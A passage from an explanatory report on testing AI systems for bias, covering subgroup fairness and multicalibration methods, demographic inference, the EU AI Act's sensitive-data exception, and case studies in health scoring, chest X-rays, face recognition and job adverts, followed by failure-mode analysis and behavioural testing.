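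*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* defines a score called significant excess as the distance from zero to the nearest end of the confidence interval. If a subgroup's selection rate is 20 points below everyone else's and the interval runs from 8 to 32 points, the excess is 8. If the gap is 25 points but the interval runs from −2 to 52, the excess is zero because the interval includes zero. The paper's training method, SAFER, applies the same idea by penalising mainly the gaps that the data support. Ordinary methods for reducing bias penalise every observed gap, so a model can lose accuracy correcting gaps that arose by chance in tiny subgroups. In the paper's experiments on sparse subgroups, SAFER balanced fairness and accuracy better than the methods it was compared with.

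Significant excess is seriously flawed as a published score because it is zero both when a tool treats a group equally and when the tester examined too few of the group's members to know. A provider can therefore get a better score by testing fewer people, as with an ordinary significance test. A provider that publishes the score should separately list the groups too small to judge.

### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

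With 30 yes-or-no traits there are more than a billion combinations, too many to test one by one. Kearns and colleagues instead treat the audit as a search problem. A tool satisfies their definition of subgroup fairness if, for every subgroup in a chosen family,

subgroup's share of the population × |subgroup's selection rate − overall selection rate| ≤ γ.

A version for false positives counts only people who lack the outcome. The family of groups might be all combinations of listed traits, or any group that a simple weighted formula can pick out. It has to be limited because every imperfect tool is "unfair" to the set of people it got wrong.

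To search the family of groups, the auditor trains a second model to predict the tool's decisions from the protected traits alone. If the traits predict the decisions better than chance, the prediction rule describes a group that the tool treats differently. The auditor does not need the tool's other inputs, which may be trade secrets. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is as hard as a learning problem for which computer scientists expect no fast method that always works, but ordinary methods such as regression often succeed in practice. A group found this way is solid evidence of different treatment because anyone can check it on new data, but finding no group is much weaker evidence that none exists.

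They also built a training method that works as a game between a Learner and an Auditor. In each round, the Learner picks the most accurate classifier given the current penalties, and the Auditor finds the subgroup with the worst violation and adds a penalty for it. One version provably gets close to the most accurate fair solution in a reasonable number of rounds, if both players can solve their step perfectly. A faster version is guaranteed to get there only as the number of rounds grows without limit. On a dataset about crime in US communities, the faster version approximately equalised false positive rates across groups defined by 18 protected attributes, while still making useful predictions. The method produces a random mixture of classifiers, so two identical applicants could get different answers, which a recruiter would find hard to explain.

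The bigger problem is that the definition weights differences by group size. With γ set to 0.01, the selection rate of a group that makes up 20% of applicants can differ from the average by 5 percentage points, but that of a group that makes up 2% can differ by 50. Ferrara and colleagues cite the criticism that this may fail to protect small groups even from severe unfairness. Kearns and colleagues argue that some allowance is necessary because nobody can reliably estimate the rate of a tiny group. A provider could choose a smaller γ, but testing against a γ ten times smaller takes roughly a hundred times as much data.

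### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) apply the same aim to scores in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They note that calibration alone would allow a lender to give everyone in a poor community the same low score, equal to the community's average repayment rate. The score would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but members who would have repaid would miss out on loans.

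A multicalibrated score is calibrated, within a tolerance α, for every subgroup in a large family. These subgroups can overlap and need not involve a protected trait. For example, if the family includes a subgroup made up of the reliable borrowers in a community, their scores have to reflect their real chances of repaying.

The method corrects an existing score step by step. Suppose the CV tool gives 400 applicants a score of 60%, and 240 of them are qualified, which matches the score. But of the 100 women over 50 with that score, 75 are qualified. If the tolerance is 10 percentage points, the algorithm raises the score of all 100 to 75%. Of the other 300 applicants, 165 are qualified, or 55%, which is within the tolerance. The algorithm then checks all the groups again, because correcting one group's scores can make another's less accurate, and it stops when no group is off by more than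 the tolerance. It adds a little random noise to its checks so that it doesn't correct for chance patterns in the sample.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved an upper bound on the amount of data required. It grows in proportion to log(number of subgroups)/(α^5.5 × γ^1.5), where α is the tolerance and γ is now the smallest subgroup's share of the population. Doubling the number of subgroups from 240 to 480 raises the bound by only 13%. Halving the smallest share multiplies it by 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45. Running time grows with the number of subgroups, and in the worst case the search is as hard as the one for subgroup fairness.

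Multicalibration is compatible with accuracy. The researchers show that the repaired score's average squared error can be within 6α of that of the best score in a comparison set, and that corrections large enough to change many scores improve accuracy. With α at 0.01, the error could still be 0.06 higher than the best score's in the worst case, which is not trivial for scores between 0 and 1.

Multicalibration does not equalise error rates, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that it sometimes shouldn't. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A genetic test that lowered their predicted risk to equalise false positives would mislead them. Multicalibration requires accurate predictions within both populations, even if the false positive rates differ. The argument is weaker for a hiring tool, because a difference in recorded qualifications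 may come from past discrimination. Multicalibration also treats the outcomes in the data as correct, and it offers little to a subgroup that has very few records or whose records don't distinguish its qualified members.

### When nobody has recorded the trait

All of these methods assume that the tester knows who belongs to which group, but often nobody does. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) gives an example, drawn from a real audit in the Netherlands, of a government agency that looks for student-grant fraud using a student's type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. Any of these factors could be a proxy for ethnicity, and the agency can find out only if it knows the students' ethnicity. Public figures by postcode were no substitute because they described all residents, not just the students who received grants.

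EU equality directives protect six characteristics. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in principle forbids organisations to process sensitive data, which includes data on four of these characteristics: disability, religion or belief, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Testing by age and sex is therefore much easier than testing by ethnicity or disability.

An organisation may ask people for sensitive data and use it if they explicitly consent. Van Bekkum notes that valid consent is often impossible to obtain. Consent must be freely given, and an applicant may fear that refusing will count against them. The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 400 of 1,000 qualified disabled applicants disclose their disability, and the tool wrongly rejects 10% of them but 25% of the other 600. The organisation would measure an error rate of 10% for disabled applicants,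 when the true rate is 19%.

**Inferring traits from name and address.** US lenders and regulators have long estimated race in this way, with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It combines two sets of census figures:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

If half the people with a particular surname are Black and half are white, and a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in a certain neighbourhood, the method estimates an 80% chance that someone with that surname who lives there is Black.

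The errors are systematic. Many Black and white Americans share surnames, so the method relies heavily on segregated housing to tell them apart, and it tends to misclassify Black people who live in mostly white areas. A married woman may have a surname from another group, and people of mixed heritage fit the method's categories badly. Such errors usually make gaps look smaller. Suppose 70% of the people labelled as group B belong to group B, and so do 10% of those labelled as group A. If the tool wrongly rejects 20% of qualified people in B and 10% in A, the rates for the labelled groups will be 17% and 11%, a gap of 6 points instead of the real 10.

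A tester could correct for mistakes in labelling people's ethnicity if those mistakes were unrelated to the tool's decisions. But a tool that penalises certain postcodes will do most harm to the people whose ethnicity the method labels most confidently, so the estimated gap may be too large. Asking a small sample of people for their ethnicity would help a tester find out whether the estimate is too large or too small.

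Names and addresses are of almost no use for inferring disability or health. The method also needs public tables of surnames by ethnicity, which many European countries don't have, and European authorities may well treat inferred ethnicity as sensitive data anyway. Inferring race from photographs may be unlawful, because the AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race. The text reproduced by Osborne Clarke exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired image collections. That exemption would probably cover a research set like the parliamentary portraits, but it might not cover guessing each applicant's race from a photograph.

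A provider can generate synthetic applicants who resemble real ones but can't be traced to anyone. They are useful for checking how a tool reacts to a changed detail, such as a career break, but much less useful for measuring error rates in a rare group. As van Bekkum points out, representative synthetic data has to start from a representative sample of real people. A thousand synthetic applicants modelled on 20 real ones reproduce whatever was unusual about those 20.

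Some trusted third parties, especially national statistics offices, already hold the missing demographic data lawfully. A provider or deployer could send such an office its decisions, and the office could match them to its own records and return only the rates for each group, so the provider would never see anyone's ethnicity. Van Bekkum thinks EU law leaves room for providers to receive anonymised data from such bodies, but not for general platforms that share sensitive data. However, statistics offices usually withhold figures for very small groups to protect privacy, so the smallest subgroups may still be missing from the results.

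### Article 4a of the amended AI Act

The original AI Act contained an exception to the ban on sensitive data for bias testing in high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments moved it to a new Article 4a and opened it to many more organisations. Providers of high-risk systems may "exceptionally" process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct the biases covered by Article 10. According to the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, they must meet six conditions, in addition to the GDPR:

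- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively;
- technical limits on reuse and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonyms, protect the data;
- only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, under strict and documented controls;
- no other party receives the data or gains access to it;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
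- its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

Article 4a now also allows deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, to rely on the exception, but it does not require them to test. The biases they look for must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination, and the same six conditions apply.

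The extension covers systems that the original exception left out. Van Bekkum cites the Dutch dating app Breeze, which the national human rights institute had told to correct bias in its algorithm. Dating apps are not high-risk systems, so the company could not use the original exception to get the data it needed. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also cite scoring tools for public permits and licences that exclude some groups. They state that the exception should apply before the high-risk duties do, so that providers can prepare. A company can therefore already test for ethnic bias, although its duty to do so starts in December 2027 at the earliest.

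The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, supported the extension in principle but had reservations. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they accepted that uncorrected bias may put people at greater risk than the processing of their data. But they feared abuse, and wanted the exception for systems that are not high-risk limited to cases of sufficiently serious harm. They also objected that the European Commission had weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary", given no examples of the systems it meant, and left unclear whether the new organisations would have a duty to test.

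The legislators met most of these objections. According to Cuatrecasas, the Council and the Parliament restored the strict necessity requirement. The final law also includes an example and rules out a new duty, but it does not adopt the authorities' wording about sufficiently serious harm.

Strict necessity may be difficult to show in practice. Van Bekkum reads the original exception as requiring providers to use the least intrusive method that works, state precisely which bias they are looking for, and use a subsample instead of the full dataset where that is enough. A sample-size calculation is probably the best justification a provider can give. If it needs 290 qualified people per group to detect a 10-point gap, it can justify collecting data on that many but would struggle to justify 50,000.

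Van Bekkum also argues that the original exception covered only biases in the datasets used for development, not biases in the model itself or those that arise when someone uses it in a new setting. The new rule for providers of high-risk systems refers to the same parts of Article 10, so this narrow reading could still apply to them. The rule for everyone else doesn't refer to those parts, so if van Bekkum is right, a deployer could have more freedom to test a hiring tool's decisions than the company that built it.

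Under the deletion rule, a provider must delete ethnicity data after correcting version 2.3, so it cannot use the data to test version 2.4, and an outsider cannot repeat the original test. The ban on access by other parties also makes it harder to bring in an independent tester. The data protection authorities stressed that they would be the main supervisors of this processing. One authority could ask a provider for more evidence on small groups while another asks why it holds so much data.

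### Groups that testers leave out

New York City's hiring law requires bias audits by race, ethnicity and sex, but not disability. When advocates asked why, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure, according to Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group. Givens was speaking at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025). Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research said at the same event that people usually measure what is easy to measure rather than what matters most.

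Disability is hard to measure because applicants often don't disclose it, health data is sensitive, and the category covers very different situations. A video interview tool may fail deaf people and work well for wheelchair users, so an average for "disabled applicants" could hide the failure. If a provider recruits 300 disabled people with 15 different conditions, it has about 20 for each, which again gives an interval from 58% to 92%. Some failures don't appear in the scores, for example when a blind applicant cannot complete the online form.

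Children are missing from test data for more practical reasons. Testers usually need a parent's consent, and many test sets come from sources that contain only adults, such as the parliamentary portraits. Results for adults may not apply to children, and a 6-year-old and a 16-year-old may need separate tests. Yet the AI Act names people under 18 as a group that providers must consider.

Tests miss other groups because of how testers define the categories. The face services in the 2017 audit returned only "male" or "female", so the audit could not measure how they treated people who are neither. A test on past applicants also leaves out everyone the process discouraged from applying.

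Even when a rate is hard to measure, it is worth collecting evidence. Wallach argued that some information about a serious risk is far better than none, and Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind suggested user tests, surveys and interviews for harms that standard tests miss. Watching ten blind applicants use the CV tool's upload page won't produce a reliable error rate, but it could quickly show that the page doesn't work with a screen reader. Article 10, in the text given by the Future of Life Institute, also requires providers to identify how they could address data gaps that prevent compliance, so noting that data on a group like blind applicants was missing would not be enough.

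## How bias arises and changes from one field of use to another

Testing a system on more people from a small group can show that it works poorly for them, but not why. The remedy depends on the cause, and the same three causes recur in studies of predictive bias.

Label bias arises when the outcome a tool learns to predict, called its label, is a poor substitute for what its users want to know. Sampling bias arises when the training data contain too few people from a group, or people who are not typical of it. Distribution shift is a difference between the setting where the provider developed the tool and the setting where a deployer uses it, such as different people, equipment or base rates. Any of these could affect the CV tool.

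| Cause | How it could affect the CV tool | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Label bias | The tool learned from managers' ratings, and managers underrated older staff | Take people with the same score and compare the groups on a second, more direct measure of good work |
| Sampling bias | Few of the training CVs came from people writing in a second language | Compare error rates by group, then retrain with more of that group's data and see whether the gap narrows |
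| Distribution shift | The provider developed the tool in one country and sells it in another | Run the unchanged tool in both places and compare how much each group's error rate changes |

The usual comparison of error rates by group can reveal the effects of sampling bias but can miss label bias completely, because the label determines what counts as an error.

### A health tool that predicted cost instead of need

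American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Because places are expensive, they use software to help choose who gets them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one of the largest of these tools. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the whole study in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

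The researchers followed 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone whose score was in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider everyone else in the top 45%. Outside testers usually see only a tool's scores, but the researchers also had the tool's inputs, the label it predicted and the patients' medical records. The inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race.

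Black patients were more ill on average than white patients with the same score, so the scores did not measure need equally well for both groups. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

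The bias came from the label the tool was trained to predict, which was the cost of a patient's care in the following year. Black patients generated on average $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but the researchers point to other barriers to care, such as transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

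### Why a test against the tool's own label would have missed it

Judged by its ability to predict cost, the tool looked fair.

| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the automatic cut-off | 4.8 | 3.8 |

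A tester who had only the first two rows would have concluded that the scores were well calibrated by race. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $5,000 of spending in one group and $4,000 in another. A patient with four conditions in the first group and a patient with five in the second would each cost $20,000. An accurate prediction of cost gives them the same score, although the second is sicker. A test for equalized odds would also miss the problem, since a perfect prediction of cost satisfies it. More training data would only make the system better at predicting cost, not illness.

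The industry's own comparison had the same limitation, because the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used tools, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost.

To estimate the effect on patients, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They compared white patients above the cut-off with Black patients below it and gave the place to the Black patient whenever the white patient was healthier, stopping when the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

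A real tool could not be expected to achieve that figure, because it has to predict patients' health, while the simulation used their actual health. The researchers therefore trained three new models in the same way, each with a different label, and tested them on patients held back from training. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
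|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made predictions of cost less accurate. Whether that matters depends on the programme's purpose. Cost is a defensible label if the aim is to save money, but the researchers cite evidence that such programmes mainly prevent sudden deterioration and do not reduce costs overall.

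Doctors' reviews corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new label combining health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, without changing the inputs or the training method.

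A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label. People who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record, so the count probably understates how ill some Black patients were. Stoyanovich and Wood also reprint a commentary by Kusner and Loftus, who recommend mapping how such data come about before using them. For this tool, the map would show that access to care affects how much is spent on a patient's needs. A similar map would show that an arrest record, the label behind the COMPAS dispute, depends on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. A provider can make label bias easier to spot by recording the target and the label separately, which for the health care tool are "who needs extra care" and "next year's spending".

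### Chest X-rays and the move to a new hospital

Underdiagnosis means calling a sick patient healthy, which can delay treatment. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that models consistently underdiagnosed patients from under-served groups more often than others. The tests used three large collections of chest X-rays and one combined collection.

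Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, examined whether developers can close such gaps and whether the correction lasts when a model is used somewhere new. They trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston, covering six training methods, four findings and four ways of grouping patients, then tested the models on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

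With ordinary training, the gaps in underdiagnosis reached 30 percentage points between age groups. A simple classifier could also predict a patient's age, sex or race from the models' internal features. Models that encoded more of this information tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that they used it as a shortcut to a diagnosis. This correlation is not proof, because a model can encode a trait without relying on it. In Boston, methods that gave more weight to poorly served groups, or removed demographic information from the features, could close the gaps with little loss of overall accuracy.

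The corrections were unreliable elsewhere. Models that were more accurate in Boston were usually more accurate in the other collections too, but the same did not hold for fairness. In five of the 16 combinations of finding and trait that the researchers checked, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was only weakly positive. The evidence on race is narrower because only one outside collection, from Stanford, recorded it.

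To locate the problem, a tester can split the new gap into parts:

gap at new site = gap at old site + (change in group A's error rate − change in group B's).

One model trained at Stanford underdiagnosed men and women at almost the same rate there. On the Boston images, its underdiagnosis rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, and the difference between these increases accounts for nearly all of the new 3.2-point gap. The provider would therefore look for what had changed for women instead of retraining the model to fix a gap that did not exist at Stanford.

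Moving a model to a new setting also changes how likely its positive results are to be correct. A collapsed lung appears in 3.4% of the Boston images, 28.4% of another American collection and 0.3% of the Spanish one. If a model detected 80% of cases and raised a false alarm for 10% of other patients in all three collections, its precision would be 22%, 76% and 2%, respectively.

Yang and colleagues found that a provider with no data from the new site should not simply choose the model with the smallest gap between groups at the original site. Across 42 combinations of external dataset, medical finding and demographic trait, models that encoded the least demographic information had smaller gaps on average. Choosing models on that basis would be harmful where a trait is a real cause of disease, as sex is for breast cancer. Closing the gaps in error rates also tended to worsen differences in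 calibration, in line with the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues proved.

The problem persists in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a model that learns from images and text together. On the Boston collection, its underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points.

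### Face recognition and the people in the database

Face recognition tests whether two photographs show the same person, which is a different task from the gender labelling tested in Gender Shades. A face recognition system's false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly reports as matches.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets each algorithm's cut-off so that the overall false match rate is 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. It then compares high-quality portraits of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth, and reports a false match rate for each of 50 such groups. The test is demanding because strangers from the same group are more likely to look alike.

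NIST last updated the table on 5 March 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the most accurate algorithm wrongly matched Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000 comparisons, and West African women over 65 about once in 50. The second rate was 358 times the first before rounding. Averaged over the ten most accurate algorithms, the false match rate was

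- about 23 times higher for people born in West Africa than for those born in Eastern Europe;
- 4.6 times higher for women than for men;
- 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35.

False non-matches, where the software fails to recognise the same person in two photographs, varied much less between groups. Grother (2026), who works at NIST, gives a similar example in *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from June of that year. An algorithm from 2023 falsely matched Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72 comparisons, and Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000.

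The largest ratios deserve some caution because small groups give noisy estimates, and dividing one by another amplifies the noise. A photograph filed under the wrong name can also look like a false match, and such mistakes may be more common in some countries' records. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation of American Scientists that the racial differences it sees in practice are closer to a factor of 1.5. He has an interest in reporting a low number, and settling the matter would take published field data.

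Sampling bias probably explains part of the gap. NIST names under-representation in training data as a possible cause, and algorithms developed in East Asia tend to do better on East Asian faces than Western algorithms do. But some experiments found that balanced training data still produced unequal results. Images of different groups can also differ in ways other than number. The BUPT-Balancedface dataset has the same number of images from each of four groups, but later analysis showed that the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the frame. The decisive test is to retrain the algorithms with different data, but most companies keep their training data secret, so only they can do this.

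When police or shops search a database, its makeup matters as much as the algorithm. Grother estimates false matches by multiplying the number of searches by the false match rate and by the number of people in the database who might resemble the person being searched for. In his example, the database holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another, and false matches occur only within a group.

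| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| False matches in 1,000 searches, with 20,000 people from group 1 and 80,000 from group 2 in the database | 200 | 8 |
| The same, with 80,000 from group 1 and 20,000 from group 2 | 800 | 2 |

The last row extends his example to a second database. With the same algorithm, the ratio between the groups grows from 25 to 400. A buyer can learn from NIST's figures that a gap exists, but not how large it will be at a particular site. Some search software also works differently from a series of one-to-one comparisons, so its users need separate tests.

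Image quality also changes between sites. The algorithm that performed best on police mugshots missed about one true match in 500, but it missed about one in 30 when comparing kiosk photographs with visa photographs.

Since NIST began these measurements, some companies have reduced the error ratio between groups within two or three years. For others, the ratio stayed the same or grew, even as their total errors fell. The absolute number of errors matters most to the people searched, but that number can still rise if a company expands its use of a more accurate tool.

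### Job adverts on Facebook

An advertising system has no obvious error rate, because nobody knows which of the people who never saw a job advert would have wanted the job. Testers therefore measure who saw the advert. In Global Witness's French figures, women made up 93% of the people shown preschool-teacher adverts and 6% of those shown mechanic adverts. If half of the users are women, the impact ratios are 0.08 for men in the first case and 0.06 for women in the second, both far below the four-fifths threshold.

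On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender when it showed job adverts to Dutch Facebook users (MediaLaws, *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*). Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights foundation, had brought the case. The institute relied on Dutch equal treatment law, which is based partly on EU law (Prakken d'Oliveira, *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited discrimination*). It said that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). Global Witness had found similar patterns in five other countries. France's equalities regulator reached a similar conclusion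 in October 2025, which Meta disputes.

Even accurate predictions of who will respond to an advert can produce an extreme result. Suppose 5% of women and 4% of men who see a teaching advert click on it. A system that spent a limited budget purely to maximise clicks would show the advert only to women, although men would respond almost as often. A test of its predicted click rates would show no error. The platform could argue that advertisers pay it to reach the people most likely to respond. But the label is the problem again, because a click measures an advert's value to the platform, while the law concerns fair access to jobs.

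Audience figures alone don't show how much of the difference comes from the platform's predictions rather than from other causes, such as competing advertisers who bid more to reach women. A provider can separate these by running adverts for different jobs at the same time, with the same budget and settings, and then repeating the test with the prediction step switched off. Outsiders can run the first test but can't switch off the prediction step.

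### What to test again after a move

A provider or deployer does not have to repeat every test after every move. It needs to repeat those whose conditions have changed.

| What changes | What may no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The field or purpose, such as using a cost score to decide who gets surgery | The link between the label and the new target | Whether people with the same score are alike on a direct measure of the new target, in every group |
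| The site, such as a new hospital, camera or database | Error rates, precision and the choice of cut-off | The unchanged tool on local cases, with each group's change in error rate reported separately |
| The population, such as a new country or age range | The list of groups at risk and the training data's coverage of them | Error rates for each group on the new list, including groups that the original test left out |

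Moving an AI system to a new field of use can change its purpose, its input and its reference data all at once. If a company takes face recognition from passport gates to shops, the purpose changes from confirming an identity to picking out suspects, the pictures get worse, and the system compares each face with a database of alleged shoplifters instead of a single passport photograph. Accuracy at the passport gate is then weak evidence of how often the shop will stop an innocent customer.

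The amount of evidence a local test requires depends on how rare the error is and how easily testers can create opportunities for it. If n independent comparisons produce no false match, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false match rate is about 3/n. Supporting a claim that the rate is no higher than 1 in 15,000 therefore takes about 45,000 independent comparisons without a false match. This is feasible because photographs of 1,000 local people form 499,500 pairs, although pairs that share a person provide less evidence than independent pairs.

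A hospital has a harder task because it cannot create patients with the condition to test on. Detecting a 10-point gap takes about 290 people with the condition in each group, under the assumptions used earlier for qualified applicants. If only 0.3% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, the hospital needs about 97,000 images per group to find 290 cases. Few hospitals could do this alone, so several would have to pool their results, or the provider would have to collect them. In the meantime, a hospital can look for warning signs that are easier to check, such as differences between its base rates, equipment and mix of patients and those in the provider's test. It can also run the tool for a few months without acting on the results.

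Passing a local test once is not enough, because patients and equipment change while the software stays the same. Yang and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring overall performance, performance by group and patient outcomes. Grother similarly advises users of face recognition to measure their own false positive rates, find out who matches whom, and raise the cut-off for a match if necessary.

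The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot alleged shoplifters between 2012 and 2020 without testing the system's accuracy before or after installing it. It also had no procedure for recording false alerts. The company often used poor pictures, and used the system mostly in non-white neighbourhoods. Federal regulators found that false positives were more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

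## Finding edge cases and failure modes

The bias profile lists the risk that the CV tool rejects qualified older applicants, so a provider can measure how often this happens. Other failures are not listed anywhere. For example, the tool might lose the work history from any CV with a two-column layout, and a comparison by age or sex could easily miss this. To find such failures, testers look for edge cases, which are rare or extreme inputs within the intended purpose, and failure modes, which are the recurring ways a system goes wrong. Four methods are common, and each misses failures that another can catch.

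### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) can start before anyone runs the system. It dates from a US military procedure of 1949, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, according to *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022). It requires a map of the whole process, including foreseeable misuse, and a team whose members know its different parts. For each step, the team lists what could go wrong, why, and with what effect. It then gives each cause three scores from 1 to 10 and multiplies them:

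risk priority number = occurrence × severity × lack of detectability.

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) works through a hospital process in which a model analyses a scan and doctors interpret the result. An occurrence score of 1 means a failure happens less than 0.01% of the time, and a score of 10 means it happens more than 5% of the time. A detectability score of 10 means a failure has more than a 20% chance of going unnoticed.

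| Cause of a wrong model output | Occurrence | Severity | Lack of detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hardware fails | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| The scan is outside the range the model can handle | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| The model is not robust to small changes in the scan | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

The result is a ranked list of where the hospital should act first. Mercolli and his colleagues add a fault tree, which starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes. In their example, a faulty model output leads to the wrong prescription only if the doctors also overlook the error. Better checking by doctors would therefore lower the detectability score. Lowering that score from 10 to 4 would reduce the risk priority number from 240 to 96, but the hospital would still have to test whether doctors catch the errors.

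The scores are mostly expert guesses. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that when staff at a British radiotherapy centre scored 34 failure modes separately, their scores for half of them differed by more than five points on at least one scale. Multiplying the scores is also a problem, because they are only ranks. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) points out that a frequent minor failure (severity 3, probability 8, detectability 8) and a rarer serious one (8, 3, 8) both come to 192. Raising severity by one point lifts the minor failure to 256 but the serious one only to 216. A team can avoid the worst effects by reviewing every severe failure, whatever its combined score.

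Shebl and her co-authors also checked which failures the method misses. Two English hospital teams had analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. The hospitals' incident database held 22 relevant reports from three years, and the teams had anticipated the type of failure in 13 of them. They had not listed missed doses, the most common type, which accounted for seven reports. Staff report only what they notice, so the teams may have missed more failures than the database shows.

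Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) takes time. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a hospital trial in which staff proposed 19 analyses, completed eight and dropped seven because participants were too busy. A language model could draft the list of possible failures, but *SAFARI* (2026) found that models analysing car hazards often identified the main malfunction and left out the conditions that made it dangerous, such as a bend in the road, a slippery surface or poor visibility.

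Because FMEA examines one step at a time, it can miss failures in which no single part breaks. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who follows it. In an alternative called system theoretic process analysis, analysts map who or what controls each part of a process and consider what happens if an instruction is missing, wrong or late. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 industry practitioners about both methods and concluded that either could give risk work a useful structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace.

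### Behavioural tests

A behavioural test changes an input in a known way and checks the output. Testers only need access to the system and a clear idea of what it should do. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a method called CheckList. Testers draw a grid with a row for each capability, such as handling negation or typing errors, and a column for each of three types of test.

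| Test type | Example for a tool that labels text as positive or negative | Example for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: a simple input with a known answer | "The food is not poor" should not count as negative | A CV that plainly meets every requirement should get a recommendation |
| Invariance: a change that should make no difference | Replacing one city with another should not change the label | Moving the same text into two columns should not change the recommendation |
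| Directional expectation: a change that should push the result one way | Adding an insult should not make the text more positive | Adding a relevant qualification should not lower the score |

Templates then turn one sentence pattern into hundreds of inputs, and each test produces a failure rate. In November 2019 the researchers used this method on sentiment analysis tools sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Microsoft's tool failed on 19% of simple sentences like the one about the food, Google's on 54% and Amazon's on 29%. Changing a place name altered the result in 7%, 21% and 15% of cases, respectively. Adding a clearly negative phrase made Google's score noticeably more positive in 35% of cases.

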